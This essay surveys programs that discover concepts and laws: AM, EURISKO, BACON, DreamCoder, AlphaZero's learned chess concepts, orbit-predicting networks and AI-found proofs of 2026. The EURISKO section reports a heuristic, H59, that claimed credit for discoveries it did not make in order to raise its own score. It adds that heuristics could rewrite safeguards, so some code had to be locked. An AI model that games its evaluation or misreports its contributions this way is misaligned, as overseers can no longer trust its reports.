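1. AM looked for examples of equality by testing random pairs of structures, and hardly any matched. (In Lenat's illustration with lists, 2 pairs out of 244 do.) One heuristic recommends weakening any test that succeeds this rarely.
2. Two lists are equal if their first elements match and the rest of the lists match in turn. Dropping the comparison of elements leaves only the requirement that both lists end at the same point, so the weakened test was "same size". Another weakening gave "same first element", which led nowhere much.
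3. One of the 115 starting concepts, Canonize, takes a loose test and a strict one and looks for a standard form, such that two things pass the loose test exactly when their standard forms pass the strict one. For "same size" and "equal", AM found that it could replace every element with the symbol T. Three apples and three chairs both become (T T T). Lenat renamed these rows of Ts "Numbers".
4. AM then restricted its old operations to the new objects. Pouring two collections of Ts together is addition. Going through one collection and putting down a copy of the other for each T is multiplication, which AM also reached by other routes.
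5. Another heuristic recommends looking at the inverse of any interesting operation. The inverse of multiplication lists all the ways of factoring a number, and merging those lists gives the numbers that divide it.
6. A further heuristic recommends looking at extreme cases, so AM looked for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with no divisors, and only the number 1 with one.

In a session that Lenat reproduces at length, AM found 24 numbers with two divisors and 11 with three. All 11 were perfect squares, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. AM put the probability of a coincidence below one in a thousand and raised the interest score of the two-divisor numbers from 100 to 600. Lenat typed in the name "Primes" for them.

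AM then conjectured that every number above 1 is the product of exactly one collection of primes, which is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic. It also conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture, and commented that this would be "cute but useless". The comment came from a heuristic which predicted that, because AM had defined primes through division, only conjectures connecting them with division or multiplication would be useful. AM had no notion of proof, so it tested both conjectures only on examples.

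### What came from Lenat, and where AM ran dry

Lenat states that AM had no help from its user in its best run, but his own task list shows that he gave it faster procedures for square roots, factoring and finding divisors. These look like conveniences rather than ideas, since AM had already defined all three operations. The names of its concepts are a subtler kind of help. AM had a set of numbers with two divisors, and a reader who sees it called "Primes" connects it with two thousand years of mathematics.

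The starting concepts matter more. When Lenat deleted Equality, AM never rediscovered it and never reached number. It explored the differences between kinds of list instead. Canonize is nearly as important. The hard part of inventing number is the step from "same size" to an object that stands for the size, and Canonize is a general recipe for steps of that kind. Lenat acknowledges that the heuristics and starting concepts in some sense "encode" AM's discoveries. But the recipes were general. He says he refused to add any heuristic that would help in only one situation, and when he added about twenty concepts from plane geometry, AM got as far as similar triangles.

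A typical run of AM lasted about 200 tasks and ended when the computer ran out of memory. By then AM had about 300 concepts. Lenat counted 25 of the new ones as winners, 100 as acceptable and 60 as losers. None of AM's mathematics was new to mankind, but a few of its ideas prompted Lenat to do new mathematics himself.

More memory would not have helped much, because AM was already getting worse towards the end. Its heuristics were written for the concepts it started with. As it moved further away from those concepts, it had to study numbers using heuristics about objects in general, and it had no way of creating better ones. So Lenat decided to build a program that could create its own heuristics.

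### EURISKO and the trouble with editing heuristics

Lenat planned for the new program, EURISKO, to store heuristics as concepts, so that they could work on each other as they had worked on sets. In *EURISKO* (1983), he reports that the results were terrible for years. While trying to understand why, he also changed his view of why AM had succeeded.

AM had really been searching among short Lisp programs rather than among mathematical concepts. Its definition of "set of sets" was a line or two of code that checks whether something is a set and whether all its members are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" in that code gave a working definition of a similar concept. Mathematicians had shaped Lisp, and it expresses elementary mathematics so compactly that a small random change to a useful definition often yields another useful one. Lenat writes that, seen this way, it looks "much more like a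 fluke that AM worked". As AM built concepts on top of concepts, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changes to code of that length rarely produced anything sensible.

Heuristics had this problem from the start, since the condition or action of a single heuristic could take more than a page of Lisp. Lenat and Brown's 1984 article *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* made this account of the two programs well known. It is another form of the previous section's argument about search budgets, since arithmetic happened to be short to write in Lisp.

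Lenat responded by changing the language. He split each heuristic into dozens of small slots, such as one for conditions that are quick to check and one for what to print at the end, which shrank the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Small changes then began to produce sensible heuristics. EURISKO also added slots of its own, about one for every seven heuristics it found. While it was designing computer chips, its "Parts" slot filled up with hundreds of entries, so it replaced the slot with separate ones for gates, wires and other components. This is one of the few early cases of a program detecting that its vocabulary was too coarse and refining it.

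One episode shows how EURISKO edited its heuristics. A heuristic called H12 had done well many times, so EURISKO applied another heuristic, one for generalising successful ones, and changed an "and" in H12's conditions to an "or". The new version seemed relevant far more often but was truly relevant no more often than the original. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. Each had only some chance of being followed until it had a track record. One that lasted forbids changing "and" to "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

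Another heuristic, H59, quickly reached nearly the highest possible worth, and Lenat could not at first see why. He found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics could rewrite any safeguard, so he had to make a small part of the code impossible for them to change. A different heuristic recommended eliminating every heuristic the machine had written. EURISKO began to do so, but that heuristic was one of the first it eliminated, which stopped the process.

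### The fleet that won twice

EURISKO's most famous success was in the war game Traveller. Each entrant in a national tournament designed a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion imaginary credits, following more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat, who had never played, entered 146 concepts from the rulebooks by hand. EURISKO then spent 1,300 hours designing fleets, simulating battles between them, and turning the differences between winners and losers into design rules.

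EURISKO started with a fleet of twenty large, fairly fast ships, much like those of most entrants, and ended with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with dozens of small weapons each. It kept a lifeboat that had survived one simulated battle because nothing could hit it, since the lifeboat could stall for a draw while the other ships made repairs. The fleet won in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules, and a very different fleet, fast and unarmoured, won in 1982.

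Lenat says most of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes in the game's rules. For example, a hit on the crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. Lenat also went through the results every twelve machine hours or so, deleting rules he thought were wrong and rewarding ones he liked. He credited himself with 60% of the victory and EURISKO with 40%.

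EURISKO did less well in mathematics. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting, and 11 of those were valuable heuristics. But Lenat reports that none was a powerful new heuristic for set theory or number theory. He suggests that people had already exhausted the field, or that the way he represented it was too rigid. Another reason may be that EURISKO could judge mathematical concepts only by its own criteria for what was interesting, whereas in Traveller a simulated battle showed within half an hour whether an idea was any good. Its work on chip design supports this explanation, because there EURISKO could work out what a device computed and compare it with known devices, and it found a compact component that computes two logical functions at once.

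### What the critics objected to

In "AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology", Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that AI researchers were building large, impressive programs without clearly stating what theory the programs embodied. They used Lenat's program AM as an example, arguing that its techniques were obscure despite its performance. Lenat admitted some sloppiness in his thesis but thought that most of the detailed questions had answers.

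The complaint matters because a reader can't judge whether AM invented number without knowing exactly what Canonize could do, and an English paraphrase of a heuristic doesn't settle that. The Lisp explanation was also untested. It came from Lenat's experience, and nobody had run AM's heuristics on definitions in a language less suited to mathematics. In 1987 Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a "methodological failure" because no follow-up studies had examined why it succeeded and why it stopped.

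### BACON: a law from a table of numbers

BACON, Langley and Simon's law-finding program, dates from the same years and is much easier to check. Its main rules are short. If a quantity is constant, BACON states that as a law. If two quantities increase together, it considers their ratio, and if one increases while the other decreases, it considers their product.

Those rules are enough to find Kepler's third law. The table below applies them to modern figures for four planets. D is a planet's distance from the sun, with the earth's distance as 1, and P is the time it takes to complete an orbit, in years.

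| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance (D) and period (P) increase together, so BACON computes D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the period. BACON reaches this result in three steps, without any knowledge of what a planet is.

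None of this involves a new concept, since D²/P is only an intermediate step. BACON came closer to inventing one when some columns of its data contained names instead of numbers. Suppose that an experimenter connects three wires, X, Y and Z, to battery A and measures currents of 2, 4 and 6. The wires have no numbers describing them, so no rule about ratios applies. A later version, BACON.4, would make up a property by assigning the wires the values 2, 4 and 6. The property adds no information yet, because the program has just copied the currents. But if battery B then gives currents of 3, 6 and 9, dividing each by its wire's value gives 1.5 every time, which the copying did not guarantee. We call the wires' values conductance and the constant for each battery its voltage. BACON.4 thus reached Ohm's law from data that included neither property. It used similar methods to arrive at inertial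 mass, specific heat and relative atomic weights.

This is arguably a better example of a new concept than anything in AM's list, because the property has to hold on data that weren't used to define it. It is also narrow, because BACON's invented properties are always numbers attached to objects that people have already labelled, in experiments where people have chosen what to vary and what to hold fixed. People also set how much a "constant" could vary and still count as one. BACON could find Kepler's law but had no equivalent of his *vis motrix*, a name for whatever causes the motion. The same group wrote separate programs for other kinds of discovery, such as sorting chemicals into acids and alkalis.

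### DreamCoder: solving, compressing and dreaming

Kevin Ellis, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues published DreamCoder in 2021. Like Lenat, they wanted a program that extends its own language, but they gave it a clear measure of what is worth adding. The program has a library of functions and a set of tasks, most of which are example inputs with their correct outputs. It repeats a three-phase cycle.

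In the first phase, called waking, DreamCoder tries to solve the tasks by generating programs from the functions in its library, the most probable programs first. A neural network estimates which functions are likely to help with each task.

The second phase compresses the solutions. DreamCoder searches for a fragment that would make the library and all the solutions together as short as possible, and adds it to the library as a new function. This is close to the amortized compression condition that Cao and Yang propose. Programs with the same underlying idea may have no text in common. For example, a program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number may both be written in low-level steps that hide the similarity. DreamCoder therefore searches through an enormous number of equivalent ways to write each solution. Some of these reveal that both programs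 apply an operation to each element of a list, a function programmers call "map".

In the third phase, dreaming, DreamCoder trains the neural network on tasks it has solved and on made-up tasks. It creates the made-up tasks by running random programs built from the library, so their solutions are already known. A bigger library produces more varied made-up tasks.

In one test, DreamCoder started with a minimal set of Lisp-style operations and 20 basic programming tasks on lists. It solved them all in about five days on 64 processors. Along the way it rediscovered "fold" and "unfold", two general patterns for consuming and building a list, and used them to build "map" and other functions. In another test, it was given numerical examples of 60 physical laws and formulas from school and college courses, along with some general operations on numbers and lists. After eight learning cycles it had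 found 93% of the laws and formulas. By then its library contained operations on vectors and a general template for inverse-square laws, which covers both gravity and the force between electric charges. On a set of text-editing problems, its success rate rose from 3.7% before learning to 79.6% after.

Across domains, versions of the system without a growing library or without the trained network generally solved fewer new tasks than the full system. The two parts depend on each other, because the network keeps the search manageable as the library grows.

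AM would have benefited from a measure like this, as none of its heuristics checked whether a concept made anything else shorter. But DreamCoder's measure is clear because people give it tasks with correct answers. The inverse-square template was worth storing only because the designers had included several laws of that form. The physics data came from the laws themselves, so DreamCoder never faced a misleading measurement or a question that made no sense. It also needed five days for a handful of list functions, which suggests that this kind of search would cope badly with anything larger.

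### Library learning with language models

Much of the work since then has focused on speed. Stitch, which Matthew Bowers and colleagues published in 2023, searches the solutions directly for shared patterns instead of building a huge collection of rewritings. It finds libraries of comparable quality thousands of times faster than DreamCoder's compression phase.

LILO, by Gabriel Grand and colleagues, combined Stitch with a language model that helps to write the solutions. Unexpectedly, the language model made poor use of Stitch's functions when they had names like "fn_42". LILO therefore prompts the model to give each function a readable name and a short description based on how it is used, after which the model uses the library better. LILO names its own functions, whereas Lenat had to name AM's primes himself. But the names help because the model was trained on a great deal of code by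 people who use the same words, so it is partly recognising human concepts.

Since 2025 researchers have applied the same idea to agents that work on websites and in large bodies of code. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Zora Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reviews its completed tasks on a website, turns recurring sequences of clicks into functions, and tests each function before keeping it. On a standard set of web tasks, it succeeded 23.5% more often than the same agent without the functions. People still provide the tasks and the websites. A language model judges whether an attempt succeeded, so verification is also partly automated, but it is less reliable than DreamCoder's checks against known answers. Functions such as "search for a product and sort by price" save effort but would not surprise the site's designer.

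Librarian, by Žiga Kovačič, Ellis and colleagues (2025), is closer to DreamCoder. It gives a language model several separately written programs and has it write a library that they can all use. It samples many attempts and keeps the one that shortens the code most while the programs still pass their tests. It compressed the code 1.6 to 2 times better than ordinary coding agents. People supply the programs, the tests and the principle that shorter code is better.

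*SkillsBench* (2026) compares skills written by people with skills written by models, where a "skill" is a folder of instructions and code for a type of task. The human-written skills raised the agents' pass rate by 16.2 percentage points on average, while the skills that models wrote for themselves gave no benefit on average. The comparison is a little unfair to library learning, because the models had to write their skills before attempting the task rather than after solving many similar ones. Stronger models have also come out since.

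Language models make it harder to tell what a program has discovered. Everything DreamCoder started with in its list-processing test fits on a page, so when "fold" appeared in its library, the program had clearly built the function itself. When a language model adds "fold" to a library, it may only be reproducing a function that appears thousands of times in its training data.

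## Do neural networks form concepts that nobody taught them?

AlphaZero is a clearer test than a language model because it had no human examples to copy. Google DeepMind gave the program the rules of chess, and it learned by playing against itself until it was stronger than any person. If its network has a concept of king safety, it formed that concept in training.

McGrath and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that the program's network contains many ideas that human players use. Many became detectable at about the time the program's opening play was developing fastest. In Boden's terms these ideas are P-creative, meaning they were new to the program, though people already had them. It is harder to find out whether the network also contains ideas that no person has had.

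### Concepts as directions

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. One late layer of AlphaZero produces 16,384 of them for every chess position. We can treat them as the coordinates of a point in a space with 16,384 dimensions. A direction in that space is a list of 16,384 weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives the position's score along that direction. If the score is high whenever White's king is exposed and low whenever it is safe, researchers say the direction represents king exposure.

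Researchers usually find such a direction with a linear probe. They label many positions with the true value of the concept, then fit the weights whose scores best match the labels. They often report the match as R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and about 0 for a useless one.

Probes can only find concepts that people already know how to label. They can also succeed even when the network does not use the information they find in its activations.

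A failed probe is also hard to interpret. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. Probes detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may store the familiar ones in a more complicated form that the probes miss.

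### Extracting new concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, found a way to do without labels. AlphaZero chooses a move by combining its network with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the researchers therefore have a line of play that the program preferred and others that it rated worse. They look for a direction along which the preferred line scores higher at every step:

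minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is the list for the worse line, and v·z is the weighted sum described above. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights. Keeping it small sets most of them to zero, so the direction depends on few activations. In practice the inequality needs a margin, because all-zero weights would otherwise satisfy it. If the plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

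The researchers looked for ideas that AlphaZero learned late by starting from positions where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 60% of the available game points.

Most of the resulting directions were useless, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. For each direction, they collected other positions in which it separated the preferred line from worse ones. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of these positions, and trained it on some of them. A concept counted as teachable if this student improved on the remaining positions by more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.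 With the concepts that survived, 50 passes through a small set of positions raised the student to a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play to reach.

The second filter tested novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and compared how the activations varied. In the layer with 16,384 activations, those from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from the human games in 7,857. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters.

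The novelty test compares the positions that occur in games, which is only a rough guide to what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get to use it because opponents steer away from it, and the idea would then look new in the test.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described any concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

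| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight rises, three ties and two falls with that average gain must have a standard error of at least about 0.32. At that minimum, the gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but it would be much less certain than with the published 0.12.

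We also can't tell how much of the grandmasters' gain came from the concepts, because they had no comparison group like the one for the student network, which studied random AlphaZero positions. The grandmasters may simply have learned that the right answer in this study was usually a strange one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and reply that players at this level look for non-obvious moves all the time. That is reasonable, but a second group of puzzles would have settled the question. Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept.

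In one example of a concept AlphaZero had found, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on its natural square, e3, early in the game. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to g5, and retreated to e3 after Black advanced a pawn to chase it away. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, so the extra bishop move was not wasted. A few moves later, White could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game, but the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move. In another puzzle for the same concept, White prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king to gain space. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of the four afterwards.

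Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess. Schut and colleagues think the novelty lies in how AlphaZero combines such ideas and when it applies them, and they concede that the link between the two puzzles isn't immediately clear. AlphaZero may be recombining old ideas, in the sense used earlier, or it may have formed a new concept that has no word yet. The teaching results suggest that the positions do have something in common, since a student that learned from some of them did better on others.

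Google DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games, so nobody outside the company can rerun the extraction. But the puzzles are public, so anyone could repeat the teaching experiment with more players and a comparison group. There is also older evidence that people can learn from such programs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study which found that human Go players had improved since AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat the world's best.

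In the closest follow-up, *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) tried to put such concepts into words. They had language models explain strong chess moves, then scored each explanation by how well the pattern it described carried over to new positions. The models scored poorly because they often described surface features of the board. Press and Golubev then had the same models look for properties that appear after the better move but not after the alternative, much as Schut and colleagues compared good and bad lines. This nearly tripled the average score, and the method also worked in Go, draughts and shogi without adjustment. But the language models were trained on a great deal of writing about chess, so the concepts they can state are likely to be close to ones that people already use.

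### A network that predicts orbits

AlphaZero was trained to win, but most AI models are trained to predict the next item in a sequence, and predicting well may not require deep concepts. Kepler could predict where the planets would be because he knew they move in ellipses. Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether what a network learns is more like Kepler's ellipses or Newton's law.

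Researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next position, and it reached an R² above 0.9999 on systems it had never seen. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that a planet stays where it is.

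Vafa and colleagues next tested whether the network organised orbits in Newton's terms. They adapted copies of it to 100 small invented tasks, with 100 examples each. With so few examples, a network must guess the rest of the pattern, and its guesses reveal its assumptions. Each correct answer was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and velocities, which are all that Newtonian mechanics needs to predict what happens next. A network that relied on these quantities should treat two orbits alike when the quantities are alike, but this one often gave similar answers for very different orbits and different answers for nearly identical ones.

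They also trained the network directly on gravitational force. It first saw the correct force at 1% of the points in our own solar system and predicted the others badly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Five different samples of solar systems gave five different formulas:

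| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these formulas do not contain the distance. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when the numbers follow no law, so the network more plausibly had no single law than a set of wrong theories of gravity. As a check, Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same procedure then recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

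Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves chose legal next moves more than 99% of the time. But when the researchers trained such a network to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong, and the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The network had kept as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move. Training on moves still helped with new tasks. A network of the same type as the orbit predictor correctly identified which colour had more pieces 96% of the time after this training, compared with 75% without it.

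In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa illustrates the team's simplest test with a frog that jumps along a row of lily pads and calls out "left", "right" or "stay". The network receives only the calls and has to keep track of which pad the frog is on. It did this well with a few pads and got worse as the team added more.

### Was the test fair?

The planets in the main simulation are far lighter than their sun and do not pull on each other, so a planet's path reveals almost nothing about its own mass, which Newton's formula requires. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by giving the network two correct force values from each test system, which is enough to work out the missing factor. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. That network's formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which falls with distance,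 as gravity does, but is still wrong.

Vafa and colleagues test only a network's behaviour. They argue that an ordinary probe of its activations cannot show which description of the world the network uses, because many different descriptions can be readable from the same activations. A drawback of their method is that someone must name the candidate description in advance, so it can show that the network is not using Newton's description, but not what it uses instead.

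In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the original network and attributed its failure to the way it received the data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, like a word. The network therefore began training with no information about which bins were close together and had to learn this. It did so only roughly (R² was about 0.86), and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without a reliable measure of distance, the network could not find a law that depends on it.

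Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small errors during training so that the networks learned to recover from their own mistakes. The predictions improved, but Newton's law still did not appear. A network given the previous 100 positions encoded the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and force with an R² of about 0.9. With only the last two positions, the R² for force rose to 0.999 and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. They call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

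The Newtonian result is less impressive than it sounds. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's acceleration is approximately

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

and every sun in these simulations has the same mass, so acceleration and force amount to the same thing. A network that predicts the next position accurately from the last two has therefore worked out something equivalent to the force, whether or not it has a concept of it. The simulations also could not show how gravity depends on the sun's mass, since that never varied. And Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions because they knew that Newton's laws require only two. They supplied the assumption that made force useful.

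The Keplerian result matters more. The network that used more points of the orbit made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to error. Predicting orbits does not reward a concept of force, as the case of Kepler's *vis motrix* already suggested.

This also weakens the objection that the network was too small. It was about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and current AI models are vastly larger. But training a bigger network on the same task would not do any more to favor force over ellipses. The objection that the training was too narrow is stronger. A network that had to predict tides, falling stones and comets as well as planets might do better with one law than with a separate rule for each, but neither study tested this.

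Vafa and colleagues gave three leading language models of 2025 a small version of the force task, and the results were mostly poor. Later studies test more directly whether language models can rediscover physics, and they use much stronger models.

### What a pattern lacks

If a concept is a reusable idea that covers many cases, some of AlphaZero's directions qualify. Each one applies to many positions, and a student that learns it from some positions plays better in others. The orbit network's knowledge does not qualify, because it did not carry over from positions to forces. The Othello networks fall somewhere in between.

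AlphaZero cannot pick out a concept it has learned and consider it separately. The direction that represents the concept affects play whenever a position triggers it, but Schut and colleagues needed a separate algorithm to isolate it. The grandmasters could single out the concept after a few hours with the puzzles. One called the preparatory move "useful" and the pawn advance it allowed "not natural", judging the idea and how it related to others. Rule and Piantadosi's account of chunking suggests that a name lets a learner recall an idea at will and build on it. But the grandmasters, like AlphaZero, had no name for the concept, so a label matters less than being able to single the idea out. By contrast, the language models that Press and Golubev tested produced plenty of words for patterns that did not carry over.

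Revision is harder still for a network. Suppose gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. Someone with Newton's concept of force would change one number and work out the new orbits. A network that relies on ellipses would have to start again, because the orbits would no longer be ellipses. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network which computes force would cope with unfamiliar cases, but they did not test this. Even their Newtonian network does not store the exponent in a separate place. Further training could change its behaviour, but it would adjust thousands of weights at once and could disturb whatever else they do.

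## How did AI systems find the mathematical proofs of 2026?

Researchers had to extract AlphaZero's ideas about chess from its activations. A language model writes its reasoning and results as text, so it is easier to see which ideas in a proof came from the model and which came from people. Three of the searches that succeeded in 2026 involved very different amounts of human help. An OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about points in the plane in a single attempt. Anthropic's model Claude improved a bound connected with the Riemann hypothesis while a staff member who is not a mathematician encouraged it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself took Claude and a number theorist about six weeks.

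### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points.

Erdős found that a grid has more pairs of points one unit apart if one of its longer distances becomes the unit. Going one step across and eight steps up covers a distance of √65, and so does going four across and seven up. With the different orders and directions there are 16 such moves, so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 gives about eight pairs per point. 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each further prime of this kind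 doubles the number of moves, so 5 × 13 × 17 gives 32. But each new prime is larger than the last, and the grid has to grow to fit the longer distance.

The number of pairs therefore grows only like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, every large enough arrangement has fewer than n^(1+δ) pairs. He later offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

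OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. The proof constructs ever larger arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for a fixed positive δ. It gives no value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that 0.014 works. According to The Decoder, Sawin puts the gain at about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles. This gain is small, but over enough doublings the count exceeds the square grid's by any margin. The true maximum is still unknown, and the best upper limit, from 1984, is roughly n^(4/3).

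### From grids to number fields

Each grid point (a, b) corresponds to a Gaussian integer a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this number system 5 is not prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i), and factors like these generate the moves. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger systems from algebraic number theory, the study of how numbers factorise in extensions of the whole numbers. A Gaussian integer has two whole-number parts, while a number in one of these larger systems has 2f, where f can be as large as you like. In a well-chosen system a single ordinary prime, such as 101, splits into 2f factors, so getting more moves no longer requires larger primes.

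Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a shorter version of the proof. A number in one of these systems has f complex coordinates, so it is a point in a space of 2f dimensions. They use moves whose length is exactly 1 in every coordinate, take all the points in a bounded region, and keep only one coordinate of each. This puts the points in the plane, and the moves still have length 1. The number of moves is at least

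((k + 1) / r²)^f

where k is a whole number that the prover chooses and r measures how complicated the number system is. If k is large enough compared with r, there are at least ½A^f pairs among at most B^f points, with A larger than B. The number of pairs is then at least ½n^(log A / log B), and that exponent is a fixed number above 1.

The argument requires r to stay below some limit as f grows. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown long before how to build infinite sequences of number systems, called class field towers, that meet this requirement. In the shorter proof, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so Sawin's excess of 0.014 is a large improvement.

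### Who decided what

People chose the unit distance problem, but only as one of a collection of Erdős problems on which OpenAI was testing the model. Lijie Chen ran it, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, had put the unit distance problem in a top ten about a month earlier.

The model chose the method, including the decision to look for a counterexample. Its reasoning includes the idea that number systems of enormous degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI published a rewritten summary of that reasoning instead of the original, so outsiders cannot see how many dead ends came before. A valid counterexample settles the question, so the question itself determined when to stop. Two mathematicians at OpenAI,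 Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, checked the proof and then asked outside experts. One of those experts, Daniel Litt, writes that it did not take long to become convinced.

According to Bloom, nobody had found the construction before because a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős firmly believed, think it worth exploring other number systems, and know enough about class field towers to see that the necessary ones exist. Each of these conditions is fairly unlikely to be met, and the model met all four. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, misheard the news and believed for an evening that an AI had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because a computer could conceivably find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, although he does not claim that this happened.

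People improved the result quickly. Sawin noticed that one prime is enough, where the model had used several. Bloom, Sawin and others then used similar techniques to settle the sum-product conjecture, another of Erdős's problems.

### A stab at the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number, which we can picture as a point in a plane, and returns another. The points where it returns zero determine the fine detail of how the primes are spread among the whole numbers. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros that matter for this lie on one vertical line. By the summer of 2026 mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%. (Even 100% would not prove the hypothesis, because infinitely many exceptions can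 still make up a vanishing share of the whole.)

Jarred Sumner, the staff member, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again. In the new session, one copy of Claude acted as coordinator and wrote instructions for other copies, called sub-agents, which worked alone and sent back reports. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output.

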